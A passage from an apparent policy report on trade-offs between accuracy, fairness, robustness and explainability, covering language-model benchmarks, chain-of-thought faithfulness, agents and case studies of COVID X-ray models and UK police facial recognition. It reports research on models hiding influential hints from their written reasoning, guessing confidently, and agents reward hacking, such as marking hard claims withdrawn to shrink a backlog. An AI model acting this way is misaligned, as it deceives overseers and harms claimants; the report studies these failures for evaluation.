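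The census experiment didn't show this effect. The models with the fairness limit made more mistakes, but their correct answers were no easier to overturn. The limit lowered balanced accuracy by about as much without an attack as with one. The strongest attack turned 1.9% of the logistic regression's correct answers into errors with the limit and 2.4% without it. For the neural network, the figures were 3.0% with the limit and 3.3% without it.

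That suggests combining the two kinds of training may prevent the harm, but Rivas and Frank did not test the fairness limit with ordinary training, a comparison needed to confirm this. They name it as an important missing control. They also used only one data set, and the attack they used in training changed each field by at most a third of the amount allowed in the strongest test attack. A department that repairs bias in an ordinarily trained model may still find that its old robustness result no longer holds.

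### Shortcuts that explanations don't reveal

Developers often hope that explanations will expose a model's shortcuts. Early demonstrations were encouraging, such as one in which LIME showed that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them, but the people viewing such explanations often already suspected the shortcut.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether post hoc explanations reveal shortcuts that nobody suspects. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a shortcut, such as a hospital's name tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, only to the training images of one class. To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images of other classes and measured how often the network's answer switched to the linked class.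 They classified the network as relying on the shortcut if this rate was above 85%, and as normal if every such rate was below 10%.

The team then compared explanations of the two kinds of network. When testers knew about the tag or the stripes and looked at images that contained them, the attributions pointed to them. Attributions were less effective for the blurred background, which has no distinct shape to highlight. When testers had only images without the shortcut, there was no shortcut for the explanations to highlight, and those of a faulty network looked too much like those of a normal one for testers to detect the fault reliably.

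Attributions could also highlight a tag that had no effect on the network's answer. A tester who sees a highlighted tag therefore needs to check whether the tag changes the answer.

In a related study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, used explanations to decide whether to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Only some of them heard beforehand about possible shortcuts. Without that warning, none of the explanation methods helped people notice that a model relied on a shortcut. With it, only one method helped, and only when the shortcut was visible. That method measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names.

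The benefits model is in some ways an easier case, because "paper form" is a named field that an attribution can list. But suppose developers have removed that field, and paper claims usually lack an email address. The model can then use the blank email field as a substitute. An official who sees "no email address" at the top of an explanation may find it odd but has little reason to connect it with how past officials checked claims. A test on claims from another office or period is more likely to reveal that something is wrong, and attributions can then help confirm a specific suspicion. In this case, the explainability team would need the robustness team's results first.

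*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is less pessimistic. It proposes a different way to score explanations when the shortcut is unknown, and concludes that some "may be effective". The two papers may conflict less than their titles suggest, because an explanation can contain enough information to tell a faulty model from a normal one in a controlled comparison, and a person with only one model to examine can still miss the fault. The department has only its own model, so the study with people is the better guide for it. More recently, Popoola and Sheppard have argued that explanations produced after training can't certify that a model's reasoning is fair without assumptions about cause and effect. This extends the doubt from planted shortcuts to bias, though they support it with an argument rather than a new experiment.

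### Explanations that serve some groups worse

Explanations can themselves be a source of unequal treatment. Cresswell reports that Dai and co-authors found that explanations of neural networks quite often differ in faithfulness between groups. Popoola and Sheppard's survey of over 300 publications up to 2025 also cites evidence that explanations are poorer for demographic minorities.

An average can hide this. Suppose the explanations are faithful for 95% of the benefits model's flags in group A and 85% in group B. That makes 50 misleading explanations among group A's 1,000 flags and 75 among group B's 500. Overall, 91.7% are faithful, so the explanations would pass a test that required 90%. Yet more people in group B than in group A would get a misleading reason for their delay, even though group B has half as many flags. A claimant who appeals against the wrong reason may lose an appeal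 that should have succeeded.

Popoola and Sheppard want assessors to treat the fairness of explanations as a separate property. They define explanations as fair if people who are alike in everything relevant to the decision get the same distribution of explanations, whichever group they belong to. In their example, two loan applicants with identical finances are both approved, but one explanation gives more credit for income and the other counts debt more heavily. The system would pass every test of outcomes, because both applicants got the loan.

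A difference like that has two possible causes. The model may weigh debt differently for the two groups, in which case the explanations are faithful and the model needs fixing. Or the model may score both applicants the same way while the explanation program gives an inaccurate explanation for one of them, in which case the explanation program needs fixing. The department could tell which is true by changing only the group on each claim and comparing the scores.

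Equal explanations may not be equally useful either. Popoola and Sheppard list five requirements, one of which is that all groups should be able to understand an explanation and act on it. They say that no existing metric measures this. A letter that gives a faithful reason in difficult English would pass the other tests. Developers can also make a discriminatory model look fair to explanation tools, so a supplier's explanation that shows no discrimination is not enough to establish that the model is unbiased.

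### Effects by pair of properties

Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, calls the interactions between such properties understudied, and the evidence is uneven. Researchers have studied deliberate attacks much more than ordinary damage to inputs. *FairSAM* (2025) points out that few methods deal with fairness and image corruption together, although a benefits office probably encounters smudged forms more often than skilled attackers. Researchers also need better tests of how fairness fixes affect explanations, and of how adversarial training affects explanations of data other than images.

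In the table, the first property is the one developers change or rely on, and the second is the one that may be affected. The ratings show how well the evidence establishes an effect, not how large the effect is.

| Pair | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy → bias | Depends on the labels. Fitting biased records more closely can increase bias | Moderate: theory and simulations, with few real data sets that have corrected labels |
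| Accuracy → robustness | Worse if the accuracy comes from shortcuts or fragile features | Moderate: proofs for artificial data and many known shortcuts |
| Accuracy → explainability | A shortcut can raise test accuracy and stay hidden in explanations | Moderate: planted shortcuts in three image data sets and a study with 200 people |
| Bias → accuracy | From almost no loss to several points, depending on the measure and the fix | Strong that the cost varies, weak as a guide to a new system |
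| Bias → robustness | Worse in image experiments, but not when combined with adversarial training on census data | Moderate for images, weak for tabular data |
| Bias → explainability | A plain fairness penalty made a model rely more on an artefact | Weak: one simulation, not well tested |
| Robustness → accuracy | Usually somewhat worse on unaltered inputs | Strong for adversarial training on images |
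| Robustness → bias | More uneven between classes. For groups of people, better or worse depending on the measure | Strong for image classes, weak for groups of people and for ordinary noise |
| Robustness → explainability | Often clearer for images, but sometimes less faithful for other data | Weak outside images, not well tested |
| Explainability → accuracy | A simpler model can match a complex one on some tasks | Weak as a general rule: depends on the task |
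| Explainability → bias | Explanations can hide bias and be less faithful for some groups | Moderate: several studies, but no agreed measure |
| Explainability → robustness | An attacker can change an explanation without changing the decision | Moderate for the explanation, weak for any effect on the model's own robustness |

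## Measurements on language models across several properties

Experiments that change one property and measure the others mostly use image networks or small models of tabular data, which a research team can easily retrain. A department that wants a language model usually buys a finished one, and would benefit from knowing whether a model that scores well on one property probably scores well on the rest.

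### Benchmarks that score several properties

Two early chatbot benchmarks were designed to measure many properties at once, but neither scores explainability. DecodingTrust gives each model eight scores, shown in the table below. TrustLLM scores six properties, including truthfulness, by combining 31 narrower ones.

Steinle reproduces the DecodingTrust results for eight models. The two in the table date from March 2023, and higher scores are better.

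| Property | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar inputs | 73.6 | 87.6 | +14.0 |
| Robustness to attacks | 56.7 | 64.0 | +7.3 |
| Robustness to misleading examples in the prompt | 81.3 | 77.9 | −3.4 |
| Privacy | 70.1 | 66.1 | −4.0 |
| Toxicity | 47.0 | 41.0 | −6.0 |
| Machine ethics (recognising wrong actions) | 86.4 | 76.6 | −9.8 |
| Stereotype bias | 87.0 | 77.0 | −10.0 |
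| Fairness | 77.6 | 63.7 | −13.9 |

GPT-4 was the more capable model and handled attacks and unfamiliar inputs better, but it scored worse on everything else. A buyer who took those two results as a sign of general trustworthiness would have chosen the less fair model. Alpaca, an early open model, scored below both models on toxicity, stereotype bias, privacy, machine ethics and all three kinds of robustness. So a strong model can beat a weak one on many properties at once, while two strong models can each do better on different properties.

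Steinle also removed every model that another model matched or beat on all properties. If the scores always rose and fell together, only the best model would remain, but this never removed more than 48% of the candidates. That rules out perfect agreement but shows little else, because even if the eight scores were unrelated, a given model would beat another on all eight in only 1 of 256 comparisons, so most models would remain.

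Comparisons of current models often have a narrower scope. In October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a version of its Intelligence Index that combines nine evaluations covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge. None tests for bias, so the department cannot infer from a high ranking how a model would treat groups A and B.

### What preference training changes

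Developers usually finish a language model by training it on answers that people preferred. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) measured five properties before, during and after this training. They used four open models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters and a public data set from the AI company Anthropic, which has about 100,000 pairs of answers with the better answer in each pair marked by people.

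The team first trained the models to imitate the preferred answers, then continued from that point in two separate ways. In one, called PPO, a second model predicts which answers people would like and rewards the language model for producing them. In the other, called DPO, the language model learns directly from the pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Property | Test | Average change | Stage mainly responsible |
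|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype bias | Share of 1,152 biased statements the model agrees with | 150% higher | Imitation |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions | 25% lower | Imitation |
| Privacy leakage | 1,800 requests to reveal information given in confidence | 12% higher | PPO or DPO |
| Machine ethics | Share of 983 wrong actions the model fails to recognise | 31% lower | Both |
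| Toxicity | Worst of five continuations of a provocative sentence | Negligible | Neither |

These are relative changes. For instance, the share of wrong actions that the models missed fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and to 40.3% with DPO.

Li and colleagues suggest that the bias increased because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the models learned to agree. This tendency could explain some of the improvement in ethics. In the bias test, the model must say whether it agrees with a statement, and "yes" is the wrong answer. In the ethics test, it must say whether an action is immoral, and "yes" is always right because all 983 actions are immoral. A model that said "yes" more often would look both more biased and more ethical. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test would show how much of the improvement came only from saying "yes" more often.

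Li and colleagues expect larger models to show similar effects, since earlier work found that size alone doesn't make models more trustworthy in these respects. That is a reasonable guess, but their four models are small by 2026 standards, and they used a general-purpose data set. Some developers add safety labels or separate rewards for following rules, which could change the results. The experiment is evidence that preference training can move properties in opposite directions, but it is weaker evidence of which way each property will move in a new model.

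Attempts to reduce bias can also introduce inaccuracies. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* cites Google's Gemini, which produced historically inaccurate outputs after efforts to make its outputs more diverse.

Models also need new tests after compression, in which developers store each parameter with fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 3.5 gigabytes at four, but four bits can represent only 16 values, so the parameters have to be rounded. As with the smudged forms, the net change in accuracy may not show how many decisions changed or which group the new errors affected. If a supplier tested only the full model but sells the compressed one, the department has no bias or robustness results for the model it is buying.

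### Knowledge and guessing

If officials ask a language model about benefit rules, it will sometimes lack the answer, and they would much rather get "I don't know" than a confident mistake.

Artificial Analysis tests this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the method. The model has no search tools, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. A second model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number partially correct and a the number not attempted, then

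guessing rate = i / (p + i + a).

Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get fully right, rather than among all its answers. Lucky guesses count as correct, so the rate excludes them.

The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The two approximate values follow from the published net scores, which are the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

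| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | Below only Fable 5.2 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% |

The most accurate models in this table also have the highest guessing rates. But each rate covers only the questions a model didn't get right, which is 21% of them for Fable 5.2 and 52% for Argon, so the more accurate models are measured on fewer and probably harder questions.

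A model's overall ability is a poor predictor of how often it guesses. In late October, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 on the Intelligence Index and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, yet Opus guessed more than four times as often. Guessing itself makes up 5% of the index. If that part is scored as 100 minus the guessing rate, it gave Carbon an advantage of about two points over Opus, which would otherwise have been slightly ahead. At the low end of ability, Artificial Analysis lists LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, with a guessing rate of only 8%. Jackson and colleagues found the same lack of connection in 2025, when GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but guessed on 81% of the questions it couldn't answer.

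Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. From Argon to Carbon, accuracy and guessing both rose. Carbon's guessing rate also varies with the effort setting, from 4% at medium to 11% at high. A department that tested Carbon at medium effort but used it at high effort could get almost three times the guessing rate it had planned for.

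*Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes hallucination to the way most tests are graded. If only correct answers earn points, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than no answer, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess. The net score in AA-Omniscience subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong.

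Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions about benefit rules correctly, and neither gives partial answers. Both are 60% accurate. The first has a guessing rate of 59%, meaning that it answers 59% of the remaining 400 questions wrongly and declines to answer the rest. The second has a guessing rate of 4%. The first therefore gives officials 236 wrong answers, which is 28% of the answers it gives, while the second gives 16, or fewer than 3%. Both models would pass or fail any accuracy threshold together, though the second is clearly safer for an official who has no time to check.

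### Written reasoning as an explanation

Reasoning models write out their steps before answering, but those steps can leave out what actually changed the answer. An official might well take them as the explanation anyway, since they are in plain English and easier to follow than an attribution.

In 2025, Chen and co-authors at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises their results and uses the same design. Testers ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and keep only the cases where the hint changed the answer. The six kinds of hint include a suggestion that appeals to the model's tendency to agree, a visual pattern, and information the model shouldn't have used.

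When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Chen and co-authors also found that when reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Young put 498 questions to 12 open models, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs that contained one, which is a poor robustness result even without considering the models' reasoning. The share of those cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted this share better than model size did.

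Some later models do much better than the two in the 2025 study, but the exact rates are uncertain. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that play on a model's tendency to agree, two of the methods gave matching results barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.06).

In a simple keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their private reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. If a department buys a system that shows only the final answer, its officials could miss most of this evidence.

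*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. It also warns that searching the reasoning for particular words can mislead, because a model may mention a hint that had no influence. The first objection is fair if the question is whether the written steps contributed to the answer. A bias reviewer needs a stricter test, because the omitted factor may be the claimant's group.

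In the test of 500 claim letters, swapping in names from different groups changed the recommendation for 20 of them. If the model mentioned names as rarely as Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints, its reasoning would reveal the influence in about five of those 20. A reviewer who read the reasoning but never swapped the names could easily miss the pattern. Written reasoning is still worth reading because an admission that the model relied on a name gives the reviewer something to investigate, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that the name had no effect.

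### Agents that act over many steps

An agent uses a language model to take actions, such as looking up records or writing to a claimant, and each action affects what it sees next. The UK's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* treats agents as a separate type of system. Under this framework, testers examine how safely agents behave on their own, how they handle new situations, whether people can override them, and whether they "reward hack", which means meeting the stated goal in a way nobody wanted. The framework's example is a cleaning robot that stays near its charging dock and exploits the scoring without cleaning the floor.

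All four tracks still apply to agents, but the tests need some adapting. Testers have to measure accuracy on whole tasks as well as single decisions, because small error rates add up. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 67% of the time, assuming its errors are independent and it never corrects them. Testers also have to decide what counts as success. An agent told to clear the backlog of benefit claims might mark difficult claims as withdrawn, which would shrink the backlog and earn a high score on a test that counted cleared claims.

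Artificial Analysis describes benchmarks that score agents in different ways. EnterpriseOps-Gym grades an agent on the final state of the databases it worked on, which alone wouldn't reveal that the agent had opened records it didn't need. AutomationBench counts the objectives an agent completes without breaking the limits set for it, so the score also depends on how the agent reached the result.

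Bias can also arise before the final decision. Suppose the agent pays correct claims in both groups but asks people in group B for extra documents twice as often. A comparison of final decisions would find no difference, even though group B waits longer for its money. Testers would also need to compare the number of requests and the delay. Robustness is harder to measure because a typing error in the first letter can change the agent's later steps so much that the runs with and without the error have little in common. Testers can compare how often the agent succeeds at each version of the task, but this takes many runs.

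Explainability may be slightly easier in one respect, because the department can log each record the agent opened and each letter it sent. This log is more reliable than the agent's own account of what it did, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose those actions. To learn that, officials still have to rely on the agent's written reasoning, or change the case and run it again.

Human control has no obvious place in any of the four tracks. The UK framework lists autonomy as a separate attribute and suggests measuring how often officials override decisions or ask to reverse them, and how long it takes to shut the system down. It treats a high override rate as a possible sign of poor performance or low trust. A low rate is harder to interpret, because officials may be approving everything. The framework also warns that staff can lose the skills they need to check a system's work. The department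 could test whether officials are catching errors by adding some claims with known errors to the agent's output and counting how many they catch.

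## Medical, police and welfare systems tested on real cases

In proofs and laboratory experiments, researchers choose the data and usually know which fault they are looking for. People testing systems already in use have neither advantage. Four cases have enough published detail to trace what testers measured, what they missed and how the problem was discovered. Two come from hospitals, one from British policing and one from Amsterdam's welfare office.

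### Chest X-ray models for COVID-19

In 2020 many research teams reported models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) pointed out in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that these teams had taken X-rays of infected patients from one source and those of other patients from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the lettering on the images, therefore predicted perfectly whether a patient was infected.

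The team trained its own networks in the same way as the published ones, using two data sets.

| | Images with COVID-19 | Images without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Data set I | 408, from scientific publications and websites | 112,120, from one hospital in the United States |
| Data set II | 1,596, from a regional hospital system in Valencia, Spain | 96,270, from one hospital in Valencia |

Data set I was assembled the way such data sets usually are. A model that called every image in it negative would be 99.6% accurate, so researchers use AUROC instead of plain accuracy. The networks trained on data set I did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their performance on data set II. If "half" means half of the gain over guessing, an AUROC of 0.98 would fall to about 0.74. The team expected networks trained on data set II to do better on outside images, since all its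 images came from one region. These networks also did well on images from their own sources but badly on outside images.

DeGrave and colleagues then checked two other explanations for the gap. Simpler models, which might have been less prone to shortcuts, lost just as much performance. The labels might also have meant different things. Doctors tend to publish X-rays with clear signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive in patients whose lungs look normal. The gap remained when the team counted only the Spanish images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

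To learn what the networks relied on, the team used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, arrows that authors had added for publication, and the edges of the image. The team also trained generative networks to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and vice versa. The redrawn lungs became cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a real sign of disease, but the side markers and borders often changed too.

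Neither method proves that a marker affects the prediction, so the team swapped markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose when an image received a marker more common among positive images, and fell when it received one more common among negative images. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

The explanations did better here than in the laboratory study where people failed to notice shortcuts they had no reason to suspect. But DeGrave and colleagues already had a reason to look for shortcuts, because performance had dropped at other hospitals. Markers are also easy to see.

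Tests at other hospitals can also miss shortcuts. In any hospital, very sick patients are more likely to have their X-ray taken in bed, from the front instead of from behind. In both data sets, the networks could recognise the direction of the X-ray and the patient's sex, and the patients' positioning differed in similar ways. Some of the networks' remaining performance in the outside test may therefore come from shortcuts, and the team concluded that only a minority of their total performance reflected the disease itself. The ordinary accuracy test missed the fault, the distribution shift test detected it but probably understated it, and the explanations helped to identify it.

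#### Later evidence from medical imaging

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) checks the data for shortcuts before anyone builds a diagnostic model. Its "detectives" are networks that each test for one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. If a detective can tell positive from negative images, the collection contains that shortcut. The detectives found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals.

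One of those three, BIMCV, comes from the same project as the positive images in data set II. The results are compatible if the problem in data set II came from pairing those images with negative ones from another hospital and period. Mixing good images with images from elsewhere can create a shortcut. Finding no problem with sharpness and contrast also doesn't rule out a shortcut in the side markers.

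*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) identifies shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found so few clinically viable models. The paper presents free software that summarises a collection of X-rays and flags those a person should check. Checking the X-rays addresses the shared cause directly, whereas a robustness team could only report that the finished model fails elsewhere.

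Models for conditions other than COVID-19 have the same problem. In a 2025 systematic review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, models lost up to 24% of their specificity on outside data, while sensitivity stayed above 85% in most of the outside tests. Sensitivity is the medical name for recall, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom the model correctly clears. For example, a drop in specificity from 90% to 66% would raise the number of false alarms among 1,000 healthy patients from 100 to 340. A hospital that tested only sensitivity would miss this increase. The review also reports an improvement, in which artificial training images raised one model's AUROC on outside data from 0.836 to 0.933.

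### Medical models that were fair at only one hospital

Networks can infer a patient's demographic group from a chest X-ray. If a disease is more common in one group in the training data, the model may use signs of group membership as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied the effects of this in radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, with chest X-rays from six data sets around the world.

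They found that models did use such demographic shortcuts. Developers could correct for them and make a model's errors more equal across groups on data like those used in training, but the corrected models were often no longer fair on data from elsewhere. The models that were fairest on data from new places were often those that had encoded the least demographic information, and these were not necessarily the fairest on data like those used in training.

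Correcting a gap between groups at one hospital can create one at another. Suppose a model misses 20% of disease in group A and 30% in group B because the first hospital examines most of group B with an old scanner. Developers lower the threshold for group B until the model misses 20% in both groups. At a second hospital, which uses the same good scanner for everyone, the uncorrected model would have missed 20% in each group. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, the corrected model misses 20% in group A there but only about 12% in group B, and it also gives more healthy people in group B a false alarm.

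An assessor could easily overlook this fault, because the model passes its bias test at the first hospital and a robustness test at the second would normally compare only average performance. The fault appears only in a bias test on the second hospital's patients, which combines the bias and robustness tracks. The first bias test is therefore a dependent test, and a buyer at another hospital can rely on its result only if the relevant differences between the groups are the same at both hospitals.

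Many developers don't have the data for that combined test. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses*, reports that most studies of AI for kidney tumours trained and tested models on patients from a single hospital. Performance often dropped at other institutions, and one model did worse on scanners from other manufacturers. One study included only Chinese patients at hospitals in Wuhan, so it can't show how the model would perform for other populations. Reviewers have also tended to discuss the properties separately. Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, say that work covering robustness and explainability together in health care is limited. The finding on fairness therefore rests mainly on the 2024 study, while there is much broader evidence that average performance drops at new hospitals.

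### Police face searches in the UK

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, usually with images from sources such as CCTV, phones and doorbells. Cognitec's software scores how similar each custody photograph is to the picture and returns those that score above a threshold. A trained operator then compares the faces, and an investigating officer reviews any match. Police are supposed to treat a match as intelligence that needs further evidence.

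The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test the software. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. Testers searched for these people among about 180,000 images, nearly all custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups. The volunteer was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for 3,914.

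When the software ranked all the photographs, it put the right one first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, and its accuracy on this test was almost perfect for every group. But a ranking always has someone at the top, even if the person being searched for isn't in the database, so the police also need a threshold.

#### How the threshold affects each group

In the table, recall is the share of searches for people in the database that returned the right person. The false positive rate is the share of searches for people who weren't in the database that returned somebody.

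| Threshold | Recall, everyone | False positive rate, everyone | White | Asian | Black | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

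At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women is about 100 times the rate for white women. At 0.70 it is only five times as high, but the gap between the two rates grows from 10 percentage points to 57. An assessor who compared only the ratios would therefore prefer the lower threshold, even though it wrongly matches far more people in every group. The ratio of 100 is also imprecise, because there were almost no false matches among white women. The test included only 60 Black women, and their true rate at 0.80 could be from about 5% to 15%.

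At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false matches in the test, but recall was 97.9% for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people, and only 83.0% for Black men. It would therefore pass a bias test based on false positive rates but fail one based on recall. The two errors harm different people, since a false match can make a suspect of someone whose old custody photograph resembles the picture, while a missed match can leave a crime unsolved.

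False candidates usually belong to the same group as the person in the picture, so the burden also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated this burden at a threshold of 0.70 by weighting its searches to match arrest numbers. The shares of arrests in the next table come from the same figures.

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of false top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
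| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

The laboratory stressed that the mix of people searched for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. The algorithm's effect is still large here, since Asian men make up 7% of arrests but 27% of false top candidates. The imbalance may be smaller in practice, because the real database presumably holds far more photographs of white men than the evenly divided test database, so white men have more chances of being falsely matched.

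The test conditions were also easier than in real police work. The photographers retook most of the blurred pictures, and the database was about a hundredth of the real size, so each search was less likely to return a lookalike. The laboratory warned that police might have to adjust the threshold for images of different quality. It measured accuracy and bias in detail, but it didn't test robustness to poor footage or whether officers notice false matches.

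The Home Office said that at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches and is more likely to include some groups incorrectly "in a limited set of circumstances". In the laboratory's table, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of around 0.80 or lower. Police were therefore probably using a setting at which about 10% or more of searches for Black women who are not in the database would return a false match.

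#### What happened when police raised the threshold

In September 2024, more than a year before the public found out, police chiefs learned that their facial recognition technology was biased. According to internal documents described in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 to 3,500. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. The council and the Home Office refused to say which threshold police were using.

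The police lead for the database defended the reversal in a statement quoted by DESIblitz. She said the decision was not taken lightly and was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm. Police had reissued their training and guidance, and she was confident that these safeguards protected the public from the bias.

We can't tell from the fall from 56% to 14% how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of the correct matches. If police searches lost a similar share, most of the results that disappeared were false and the fix did little harm. But correct matches from grainy footage probably score much lower than those from clear photographs. If so, the police lost many correct matches, and recall in real use is lower than the laboratory measured. Potential matches may also often produce no useful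 lead. Police Scotland searched the database 3,813 times in 2023–24 and obtained 57 positive matches or leads (1.5% of searches), according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*, though forces may count leads differently.

To evaluate the fix properly, the police would have needed the number of people correctly identified before and after the change. Counting every search with a potential match as a success includes false leads, so an algorithm that returned a random face every time would score 100%.

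In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the regulator said it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards and attributed the absence of known harm to luck.

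#### The replacement algorithm and the inspection

The Home Office responded by buying a new algorithm from the company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports its results on the same photographs. At any threshold between 3052 and 3981 on Idemia's scale, the algorithm found every person in the database and returned no false matches for anyone. In this test, the weakest correct match scored higher than the strongest false one, so avoiding false positives no longer required accepting lower recall.

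Gaps appeared again outside that range. At a threshold of 7727, recall was 95.3% for Black men and 90.2% for Black women. The finding of no bias therefore applies only at certain settings, and a police force that changed the threshold would need to test the algorithm again. A perfect score also means the photographs were too easy to show where the algorithm starts to fail. With blurred pictures and 19 million custody photographs, the safe range could narrow or disappear.

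A newer version of the old software might have helped too. Police were using version 5.5 when 5.9 was current, and Cognitec, which sells the software, told Biometric Update that later versions had greatly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). However, Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that differences between groups persist across the industry in NIST's tests of software that compares one face with another.

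In November 2026, the police inspectorate reported on how officers use retrospective facial recognition searches. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, the inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators didn't know that a match isn't evidence, and some made too few further enquiries before acting. Users had also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces.

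These findings weaken the case for the lower threshold. Police had justified it by saying that officers check each match, but the laboratory's test excluded those checks, so the judgement that the bias was tolerable depended on a safeguard nobody had measured. In November 2025, forces reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. Russell Webster, who writes about crime policy, says the technology was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

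On 4 November 2026, the government promised new legislation and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*. A watchdog could require police to publish the threshold they use. Without that threshold, outsiders can't tell which row of the laboratory's table applies.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

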